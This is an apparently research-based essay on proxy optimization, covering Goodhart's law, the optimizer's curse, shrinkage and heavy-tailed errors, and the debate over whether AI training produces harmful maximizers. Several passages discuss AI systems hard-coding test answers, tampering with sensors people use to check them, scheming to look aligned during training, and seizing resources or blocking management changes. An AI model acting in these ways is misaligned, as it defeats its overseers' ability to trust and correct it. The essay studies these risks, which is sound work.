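Neth proposes a condition, which he calls Actual Balance, under which maximizing a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. It requires that the world already contains something the proxy omits that is so valuable that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it completely. He connects this to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there. The condition is hard to deny if the omitted thing is humanity's survival, since few people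 would trade that for any gain. But his result describes where optimization ends up if it continues long enough, and does not show that a real system would get that far.

### Fragile values and scarce resources

One reason to accept the fourth premise is that human values are complicated. Yudkowsky treats this as an assumption of his argument. If human values were simple, programmers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be the one people wanted. Fragility of value is the further claim that leaving out even one of these values can ruin the result. Yudkowsky uses boredom as an example. A system that captured everything about a good life except people's dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

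He also assumes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. On this view, a system might understand what people meant by "make us smile" and still pursue the literal goal. Critics who expect an advanced AI to interpret instructions sensibly must therefore explain why it would act on that understanding.

If value is fragile, good arrangements are rare among all possible ones. But the claim that most arrangements are bad depends on how people count them, a problem that the principle of indifference also had. Almost every way of arranging the atoms in a city would leave nobody alive, while most products that a company might plausibly sell are useful or at least harmless. The fourth premise will therefore seem obvious to someone who counts arrangements of atoms but not to someone who counts plausible products.

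Even if people agreed on how many arrangements are good, a search's choice would also depend on how it scores them. Suppose only one arrangement in 1,000 is good. If the score is unrelated to the omitted values, the highest-scoring option has a 0.1% chance of being good. Now suppose any given good arrangement is 1,000 times as likely as any given bad one to get the highest score, perhaps because developers trained the system on human judgments. The chance rises to about 50%. Fragility therefore supports a forecast of harm only if the score contains little information about the values it omits.

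Competition for resources is a reason for pessimism that does not depend on counting. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) reports Russell's argument that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it succeed at its task. People need land, energy and materials too. If the score gives no weight to those needs, the system could raise its score by using whatever people keep. The search then pushes the omitted values down, as it did with beauty in the table. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a universe with the greatest possible number of paperclips contains no humans.

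This reason applies only when more resources would raise the score. A system with a limited task may have little use for a whole country's farmland. The cauldron example suggests that even a limited goal can justify taking more, because extra machines reduce the chance of failure, but the gain there was only 0.0009. If acquiring the extra resources used up anything the score counts, or gave people a reason to intervene, the larger plan could easily score lower.

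### What critics dispute

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that Russell's claim about extreme values is wrong in nearly all realistic cases, because a system is likely to push unconstrained variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, and no real system does. This is plausible for plans with unknown side effects, because a system that drastically changed its surroundings might damage something its own goal depended on.

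But uncertainty has the opposite effect in the cauldron example. A system certain that four buckets would be enough would gain nothing by flooding the room. It floods the room because it estimates some chance that the cauldron won't stay full. Uncertainty therefore discourages a drastic plan only when the plan creates more risk to the score than it removes. Such caution would protect the system's goal, and would benefit people only where their interests overlapped with it.

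*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions Russell's claim for a different reason. Maximizing a variable may require unusual conditions that aren't needed to reach a plausible value. A factory that only needs to produce its normal number of widgets can leave most other things as they are. But the title suggests that minimizing variance, or how much a quantity fluctuates, can also be dangerous. A system that must hit its production target as reliably as possible is still optimizing, and it might try to prevent strikes, power cuts or a change of management, including changes that people had good reasons to make.

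Values left out of the objective may also contribute to the score. A factory's output depends on healthy workers, and a shop's sales depend on customers with money to spend, so a system that maximized either would have some reason to preserve what those people value. This protects them only as long as the system needs them. If machines can do the work more cheaply, maximizing output no longer gives the system a reason to keep the workers healthy.

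Finally, a system can push the omitted values to an extreme only if it has enough control over them. Neth acknowledges that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcomes, since other people and events also change the world. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, because those changes won't always help and could make a proxy less accurate.

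## The case that AI training does not search for harmful extremes

The argument for harm is about a system that compares a huge range of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Some researchers agree that such a system would be dangerous but deny that developers build AI this way. One of them, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that an AI which cares only about the output of a scoring procedure has an incentive to look for cases where the procedure scores too high. He thinks designing a score that would survive this search is extremely hard but also unnecessary, because developers can train a capable system that has no such incentive.

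### Reward changes behaviour step by step

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training then adjusts the system slightly to make whatever earned a high reward more likely next time. Turner has argued since 2022 that reward is not, in general, what the trained system optimizes for, because each adjustment only strengthens the habits that led to the reward. He therefore considers it misleading to describe this process as learning to maximize reward, as textbooks often do.

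Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. If it wanted reward for its own sake, it would try to seize the button. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to want that, because its training never rewarded thoughts about the button, and seizing it would leave the rubbish on the floor.

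Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant to real systems because they require far more exploration than any such system could survive. People can decide never to try a drug, even one they would find extremely rewarding. If the proofs applied to people, he writes, they would end up crossing the world to take it.

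Turner argues that although training favours systems that earn high reward, it need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people do not try to pass on as many as possible. If a system gets a reward only for reaching a red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as it favours earning reward.

This reply concerns what a trained system wants, but the argument for harm can also rest on what training favours, whatever the system wants. For example, a model asked to write a program may hard-code the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner points out that this is an unintended way of doing the task and doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. That distinction is fair, but a high score with little true value is still what the argument for harm predicts. His account does make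 some failures less likely than others, because training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries. Training will therefore find cheating on a test much more easily than a plan to fill the universe with molecular smiley faces.

Some critics think Turner is wrong about motives too. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Critics also cite AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. Turner suspects that the most important factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it is running. He has also become less confident about language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. They already have a concept of reward by then, so reinforcement learning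 could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that puts reward first.

### Pursuing a goal without maximizing it

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful systems need to maximize anything. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its rules would make it more single-minded. No physical system can maximize perfectly, because the calculations would take too long. Systems therefore vary in how closely they approximate maximizing, and Grace thinks developers have commercial reasons to keep theirs far from it. If maximizing does damage whenever the goal is slightly wrong, customers will see this on a small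 scale and prefer something more predictable. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept this argument for tasks such as driving a car. But some goals are beyond anything humanity can currently achieve, and a system that reliably achieved one would, almost by definition, have to find a new method. Competition also makes goals harder. An AI that places election advertisements might be harmless, but once both parties have one, each needs a system that can beat the other's.

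In their reply, they explain why people would want AI systems that find unfamiliar plans. They argue that these plans would tend to be harmful because most include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. This is the argument from resources again, and as in the cauldron example, it depends on whether those steps would produce a net gain in score.

### Learning from human examples

Optimists also expect AI systems to pick up human habits from their training data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that virtually all AI systems learn to imitate some collection of examples. If the examples show people pursuing certain goals, a model that imitates them well will behave as if it had similar goals. Pope adds that a behaviour is easier to teach when developers have more examples of it. In one of Yudkowsky's test problems, an AI must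 copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Nobody has done this, so there are no examples to learn from, but human writing contains countless examples of people acting on ordinary human values.

Pope also argues that a model can predict text well without wanting to. Water reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill, but lakes do not dig themselves deeper to reduce it further. Similarly, a language model can predict text without trying to make the world more predictable.

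Yudkowsky often cites evolution as evidence that training can produce unintended goals. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up liking ice cream and using contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on this analogy and offering no theory that data could refute. Pope objects that evolution changes genes, which determine how a brain learns, but can't edit what a particular person has learned, whereas AI training directly changes the numbers that store what a model has learned. People like ice cream because eating it activates their brains' reward system, so the lesson Pope draws for developers is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions.

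Pope admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use a second AI model to assign rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards. Jenner and Treutlein point out a further limit of imitation. Human examples can teach a system to do what people already do, but nobody has examples of performance far beyond human ability.

### Counting possible goals

The case for harm relied partly on a counting argument, that most arrangements of the values a score omits are bad for people. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a process that draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys is much more likely to produce an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

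Carlsmith has made a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to pursue its own. A schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals to behave well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

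Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about a neural network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits, a task with 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on only 992 questions. A network that gets all of those right could still answer the remaining questions in about 10^430,096,561 different ways, almost all of them wrong on nearly every question. The network learned to answer new questions too, although one would expect from these counts that it would memorize its 992 answers and fail on the rest.

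Training could in principle end up with a bad network. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some on purpose by rewarding networks for doing badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on everything else, though their internal numbers were usually close to those of networks that worked well. Yet ordinary training avoided the bad ones, and in one case it reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the AI argument with a creationist one. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that nobody could find a working one at random. But neither natural selection nor the training of networks works by picking at random.

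Some defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on their essay, thinks the count should cover the programs that produce each behaviour, since many more programs produce simple behaviours than complex ones. Suppose a program is 20 binary digits long. A rule that needs only 5 digits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs produce it, while a rule that needs 15 digits leaves 5 free, so only 32 do. Addition is a simple rule, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn it. But helpfulness need not be the simplest goal, so the count could favour an unwanted one. Byrnes adds that if an AI is capable of scheming, giving the right answers during training is the best way to advance any goal it might have, so training can't rule any of them out.

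Another commenter answered with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). A system trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in about 2% of the training levels, the system learned to go for the coin. Countless odd rules would have fitted the new levels equally well, but they were more complicated than the intended one. Byrnes replied that game-playing systems are nowhere near capable of scheming. He agreed that counting is negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

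So the number of bad goals means little until someone explains which goals training favours. That weakens the fourth premise, but the experiments with addition and coins show only that training can favour the intended behaviour when its rewards distinguish that behaviour from the alternatives, not what happens when a bad option scores higher than a good one.

### Typical faces and extreme faces

Grace uses faces to question whether human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky's boredom example suggests. A face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but image generators do not leave out noses. She shows eight computer-generated portraits from a website, without picking the best ones, and they look like ordinary people, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget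 the nose. She expects a system that learns from plenty of data to make smaller errors. People's values also differ from one another, so a small difference between an AI's values and human values need not be a disaster.

Jenner and Treutlein agree that errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome and s′ is the one with the highest score, then

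U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε,

so choosing by the score loses at most 2ε. They worry instead about a score that is accurate in most situations and badly wrong in a few. For example, an AI might tamper with the sensors that people use to check its work. If developers trained the score on human judgments, it could be very high in this case, because everything would look fine to the people judging.

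They also reply that Grace's face example shows only what happens when a system produces typical examples. Researchers can instead take a face classifier, which rates how much an image looks like a face, and search for the image it rates highest. With current classifiers, that image doesn't look like a face. Soares made the same objection to Grace.

Others asked why anyone would use a classifier this way, since people who want a picture of a face use a generator, and even the generator's most typical face looks normal. Turner argues that agents with ordinary values don't search for extremes either. A person who wants friends doesn't look for whatever would most strongly activate the part of their brain that recognizes potential friends.

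But typical results are often not good enough. One commenter pointed out that the most probable essay, according to a language model, might be a single word. Finding an unusually good essay requires a judgment of quality, and that judgment could be wrong. The face example therefore supports optimism about systems that imitate, but gives much less reason for optimism about systems that developers push to do better than their examples.

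### Adding search to imitation

Developers can search for extreme answers by generating many from the same model and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets top marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The chance of ending up with such an answer is 0.01% with a single sample, 1% with the best of 100, and 63% with the best of 10,000. The model is the same in each case, so inspecting its typical answers would reveal almost nothing about the answers that repeated sampling selects.

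Belrose and Pope discuss a hospital where a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even with an enormous number of suggestions, the classifier would not pick a plan to hack the hospital's computers or blackmail its managers. The classifier learned from past medical plans, so the winning plan would exaggerate whatever made those plans look safe. It might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

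This is a good argument against scheming, but it supports the view that optimization causes harm. The system has no hostile goal and does not seek power, but if it chose endless cleaning for a patient who needs surgery, the patient would be worse off than with an ordinary plan that nobody had selected.

Reinforcement learning can add search too, although developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Belrose and Pope compare this to updating a belief, with the original behaviour as the prior and the reward as evidence. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is

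P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can give either an ordinary answer or one that exploits an error in the reward. The exploit starts out a million times less likely but earns 5 more points. With β = 1, its probability rises to only 0.015%. With β = 0.5 it is 2.2%, and with β = 0.25 it is 99.8%. Imitation protects against a rare exploit only while the penalty is strong compared with the reward the exploit earns.

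### Selection can improve outcomes

Optimists therefore can't rely on the claim that AI development involves no search. They can make the stronger claim that searching with a good proxy improves outcomes. Suppose the proxy and the true value follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 options by proxy score will average about 2.5 on the proxy and about 1.25 in true value. The chance of a true value below −3, the threshold for catastrophe in the report's first table, falls from about 1 in 740 to roughly 1 in a million. The chance of a triumph, above +3, rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 40.

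Here optimization shifts the whole distribution toward benefit, even though the correlation is only moderate and the chosen option is usually worse than its score suggests. This requires the correlation to hold among the highest-scoring options as well as ordinary ones. Normal-looking faces and correct additions are evidence only about ordinary cases. How far the correlation extends beyond them depends on the measure and on how many options the search covers.

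Turner has described an observation that would prove him wrong about motives. After standard reinforcement learning, a system that had to choose between doing its task and getting higher reward would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself. But the hospital's system could show none of this behavior and still choose a plan that left patients untreated.

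A better test of the claim about outcomes would compare a model's answers with and without selection. Researchers could steadily increase the number of candidates or the amount of reinforcement learning, and have experts judge the results by a method that the scoring program does not use. It would count strongly against the optimists if the selected answers were often worse than a single random answer from the original model. A decline in quality from an earlier peak would not be enough to count against them if the answers were still better than the original model's.

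## The optimizer's curse: why the chosen option disappoints

When a company picks the investment with the highest estimated value, it should expect disappointment even if its analysts' estimates are unbiased, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The estimate is a proxy for the investment's true value, which Smith and Winkler define as the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A consultant's study might cost $50,000 when a complete analysis would cost millions, so the estimates contain errors.

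### Choosing among three worthless options

Suppose three options each have a true value of 0. The estimates of these values are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it matches the true value on average, and it is too high as often as it is too low.

Each estimate has a 50% chance of being negative, so all three are negative one time in eight, and the highest is positive seven times in eight. If Φ(x) is the chance that one estimate is at most x, the chance that the highest of the three is at most x is Φ(x)³. Under this distribution, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is really worth 0, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

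The expected disappointment increases with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

A short proof shows that the result doesn't depend on bell curves or worthless options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for any number of options with unbiased estimates. Let V stand for an option's estimate and μ (mu) for its true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really best. Then V_c is at least as high as V_b, because c has the highest estimate, and μ_c is no higher than μ_b, because b is the best. It follows that

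V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left side is the disappointment with the chosen option. The right side is the error in the estimate of the best option. That error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the best option does not depend on them. So the average disappointment can't be negative, and it is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

When one option is clearly better than the others, the chooser will usually find it, and the curse is weaker. Smith and Winkler gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, then corrected them after a reader found an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the expected disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05. The curse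 fades more slowly than the original paper suggested.

Errors that the options share also weaken the optimizer's curse. Several plans for an oil field, for example, may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the chooser picks a high estimate whenever there is one. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the chooser is not disappointed on average.

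### More search can bring more disappointment and more value

In these examples, the chooser loses nothing by picking the option with the highest estimate. When all three options are worth 0, a random choice would have done no better. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post, that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate and not a bad decision.

The difference is clearer when some options really are better than others, as in the bell-curve example near the start, where true value and error each had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose someone chooses the option with the highest proxy score from a given number of options.

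| Options compared | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

As before, the chosen option's true value is on average only half its estimate. But the option with the highest estimate out of 1,000 is worse than the average option only about once in a thousand times. Someone who could see the true values would get 3.24 on average, so the estimation errors lower the chooser's average result by about 0.95.

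Disappointment and true value both increase with the number of options here. An observer who saw only the growing gap between promise and result might conclude that optimization was making things worse, when it was making them steadily better. (The steady improvement depends on the shape of the errors, and it can stop if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are less rare than on a bell curve.)

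In this example, knowing about the curse would not change the decision either. Halving every score would give an accurate forecast of the winner's value, but the same option would still rank first.

### How search comes to favour what people understand least

The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a chooser has unbiased estimates of 100 options, all with a true value of 0. The estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 90 familiar options and 3 for the 10 novel ones.

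The chosen option is novel about nine times in ten, even though only a tenth of the options are novel. The highest novel estimate averages about 4.6, compared with about 2.5 for the highest familiar estimate. Novel options also produce most of the very low estimates, but these don't affect the outcome because nobody chooses those options. The expected disappointment is about 4.7, compared with 2.5 if all 100 options had been familiar.

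Over many attempts, the errors for each option still cancel out, as they should if novelty only widens uncertainty, but the errors for the chosen option do not. Symmetric uncertainty about the novel options has produced a strong preference for them, even though they are no better.

Whether this preference does harm depends on the true value of the novel options. The next table varies that value and keeps the familiar options at 0.

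| True value of each novel option | Chance that the winner is novel | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | −0.73 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 97% | +0.97 | +0.1 |

Choosing the highest estimate does harm relative to baseline if novel options tend to be bad, as in the earlier choice among ten actions, but helps if they tend to be good. The size of the errors therefore explains why a search would select unfamiliar options, but not why those options would be harmful. Showing that they would be harmful requires a separate argument, such as Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. A critic could answer that familiar options were once novel too, and many of them turned out well.

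Even without such an argument, unreliable estimates can make a chooser miss better options. Suppose the true values of all 100 options, familiar and novel, vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate now averages about 5.1, but the option with that estimate is worth about 0.9. Ignoring the novel options and taking the highest familiar estimate would yield about 1.75. Choosing among all 100 is still better than choosing at random, but it yields only about half as much as choosing among the familiar options.

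A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with an estimate of the number of coins inside and how reliable that estimate is. One box has a very reliable estimate of 50. The commenter produced the other nine estimates by rolling two 20-sided dice for each box and adding the difference to the true number. The highest of these estimates was 60. But each of the nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who took the box marked 60 would have got 15 fewer than they expected and about 5 fewer than if they had taken the box marked 50.

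*The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises concerns about how people compare charitable causes. A reader of the essay pointed to Denrell and Liu (2012), which shows that if reliability varies enough between options, the one with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice. The reader worried that this might apply to AI safety research, whose value is much harder to estimate than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

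### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior about options of that kind. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation τ (tau), and an option's estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ (sigma). The adjusted estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

The fraction in brackets, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance between the estimate and the prior average that the chooser should keep. With no error, the fraction is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. As the error grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the adjusted estimate approaches the prior average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Senn (2008) describes the same result as an average of the prior and the data, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance (σ² or τ²).

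*Error adjusted expected value* (2011) reports an example from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. A restaurant with 200 online reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. Suppose, for illustration, that restaurants average 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that reviews of the same restaurant have a standard deviation of 1. The formula keeps 98% of the first restaurant's lead over the average but only 43% of the second's, so their adjusted ratings are 4.73 and 4.14.

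In the example with 100 options whose true values vary, the formula multiplies each familiar option's estimate by 0.5 and each novel option's by 0.1. An estimate of 5 for a novel option shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 3.5 for a familiar one shrinks to 1.75. The chooser now almost always picks a familiar option, and the chosen option's adjusted estimate and true value both average about 1.75.

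The expected disappointment disappears because each adjusted estimate is the average true value of that option given everything the chooser has seen. The choice depends only on what the chooser has seen, so it gives no further information about the true values, and the chosen option's average true value equals its adjusted estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the adjustment improves decisions on average. The chooser takes the option with the highest average true value given the evidence, and no other rule using the same evidence can do better.

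The formula does not include the number of options, even though the curse gets worse as options are added. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* when the number can be left out. If a company tests many different changes to a product and launches the ones that do well, the prior already accounts for most high results being partly luck, so no further correction is necessary. But if the company tests a single change many times and looks only at the successful tests, it needs to correct for having ignored the others.

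Mudd and colleagues at Meta tested the method on 167 real experiments that each had a replication. Compared with taking the results at face value, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by about 12%, and a version that lets the assumed spread of true effects differ between experiments reduced it by about 21%. So the remedy can work in practice, at least for a company with a large record of similar experiments and a good measure of the noise in each one.

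### Novelty makes the correction unreliable

Ben-Haim objects to the remedy on practical grounds, since a chooser may have no way to get the probability distributions it requires. The formula depends on how much the true values vary and how large the errors are. For familiar options, people can compare earlier estimates with what happened, but a new kind of technology may have no earlier cases.

The chooser can't get the missing information from the estimates alone. In the example, the novel estimates have a variance of 10, of which 1 comes from true value and 9 from error, so the chooser should keep 10% of each estimate. The estimates would look the same if 9 came from true value and 1 from error, but then the chooser should keep 90%.

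If the chooser wrongly assumes that estimates of novel options have errors as small as those of familiar ones, the formula halves every estimate. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction removes some of the disappointment without improving the choice. The chosen option is still novel about three times in four, and the chooser expects a value of about 2.6 but gets about 0.9.

Discounting estimates too heavily also does harm. If the novel options vary as much as their estimates suggest, the best-looking one is worth about 4.4 on average. A chooser who keeps only 10% of that option's estimate would reject it for a familiar option worth 1.75. Discounting everything unfamiliar would protect people from bad inventions but also deprive them of some very good ones.

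*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why ignorance tends to produce too little shrinkage. People who know little about the true values usually choose a wide prior, which treats extreme values as fairly plausible. With a very wide prior, the fraction in the formula is close to 1, so the adjusted estimates barely differ from the originals and most of the disappointment remains. The proof that the remedy works assumes that the chooser's prior matches how the true values vary. Mudd and colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially when someone has selected the results.

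An AI system could apply shrinkage to its estimates, but this would help only with errors in predicting its own objective. If that objective were citations, as in the earlier example of the good scientist, shrinkage could make the system's citation forecasts accurate. It would not correct for the difference between citations and good science, because nothing in the system's data measures it.

### Checking the winner with a second estimate

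One way to avoid disappointment without a prior is to use two independent estimates of each option, one for choosing and the other for predicting the result. The second estimate does not influence the choice, so it is as likely to be too low as too high. In the example with 90 familiar and 10 novel options, the winner's first estimate averages 4.7, but its second would average 0, its true value.

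Machine learning researchers test a model on data that they did not use to train or select it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the same bias arising when people use one estimated model both to choose a policy and to judge how well it will work.

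The curse can also arise inside a learning algorithm. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a system estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimate among the actions that could follow it. That estimate tends to be too high, and the error carries over into the estimate for the earlier action. Hado van Hasselt's alternative, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the following action and the other to value it.

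Splitting the evidence leaves less data for each estimate, so the choice itself may be worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for experiments depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate of the winner's value or a low risk of regretting the choice.

Ben-Haim proposes choosing the option that could withstand the largest error and still be good enough, rather than seeking the highest value. In a simple version, the chooser subtracts the minimum acceptable value from each estimate and divides the result by the typical size of the error. For example, a familiar option might have an estimate of 2.5 and an error size of 1, and a novel one an estimate of 4.6 and an error size of 3. If the minimum is 1, the familiar option wins by 1.5 to 1.2, but if the minimum is 2, the novel option wins by 0.87 to 0.5. This method needs no prior, but the chooser still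 has to know how much less reliable the novel estimates are.

A second estimate helps only if its errors are independent of the first estimate's errors. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that looks safe to human reviewers because of a flaw they can't see. Another group of reviewers with the same training may give it the same high score. Their agreement would make people more confident in a plan that both groups had overrated for the same reason.

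## When harder optimization makes the real result worse

Researchers have worked out mathematically some of the conditions under which choosing the highest-scoring option does harm as well as causing disappointment. Selection leaves people worse off than a random choice would when the largest overestimates belong to bad options. This can happen, for example, when a system raises its score by using up something that people value but the score omits. If the errors are unrelated to true value, even enormous errors leave the chosen option about as good as one picked at random.

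### Large errors can make selection useless

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models optimization as a cutoff on the proxy score. The system discards every option below the cutoff and picks one of the rest at random. The paper examines what happens to the average true value of the remaining options as the cutoff rises without limit.

If the errors are independent of true value, the effect of stronger optimization depends on the tails of both distributions. If true value has no upper limit and large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, as they do on a bell curve, the average true value of the selected options keeps rising. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, that average eventually falls back to the average of all options. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the result, because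 the system ends up doing as well as a random choice, not worse.

The difference comes from the most likely way to get a very high score. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an option scores 20. If the errors follow the same bell curve, true value and error each account for about half the score, as before, because a true value of 10 plus an error of 10 is far more likely than a 20 from either one alone. Now suppose the errors follow a power law, with the probability of an error of size x falling in proportion to 1/x⁴. An error of 20 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 10, while a true value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer than a true value of 0. Almost every option that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

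El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If the errors are exponential, which is the border between light and heavy tails, the average true value of the options that pass the cutoff rises with the cutoff and then levels off. Once the cutoff is above 1, raising it removes the same share of good options as of bad ones. With an average error of 0.2, the average true value then stays at 0.81. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless but does no damage.

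With power-law errors, the average true value of the options that pass the cutoff first rises as the cutoff increases, then falls back toward 0.5. They call this strong Goodhart, in which higher scores among the passing options go with lower true value. Suppose the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to 1/x^3.5 and the cutoff is 10. Options with a true value of 0 that pass have an average score of 16.7, while those with a true value of 1 average only 16. The option with a true value of 0 needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Optimizing past the peak therefore lowers the average true value, but never below that of a random pick.

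The decline can begin early. For this kind of case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions. In another of their examples, true value also follows a power law, though with a thinner tail than the errors, and the decline begins only when the system keeps about one option in four million. If true value has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes a better guide as the cutoff rises. A decline may even reverse in some cases. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated errors from a log-normal distribution, true value rose, fell, and then rose to a new high, although they caution that the calculation may be unreliable.

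Heavy tails can also defeat the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Suppose one of the original model's answers in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. After further training, the model might give such an answer once in 10,000 tries and otherwise behave exactly as before. This would add at least 100 to its average reward. The penalty usually depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is roughly the new frequency of the rare answers times the logarithm of how much more common they have become:

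0.0001 × ln(10¹⁴) ≈ 0.003.

The model gains 100 points of reward for almost no penalty, and its average true value hardly changes unless the rare answers are extremely harmful. Training may never reach this solution. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow true value to rise. The reward models they tested also appeared to have light tails.

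### Harm depends on which options have the errors

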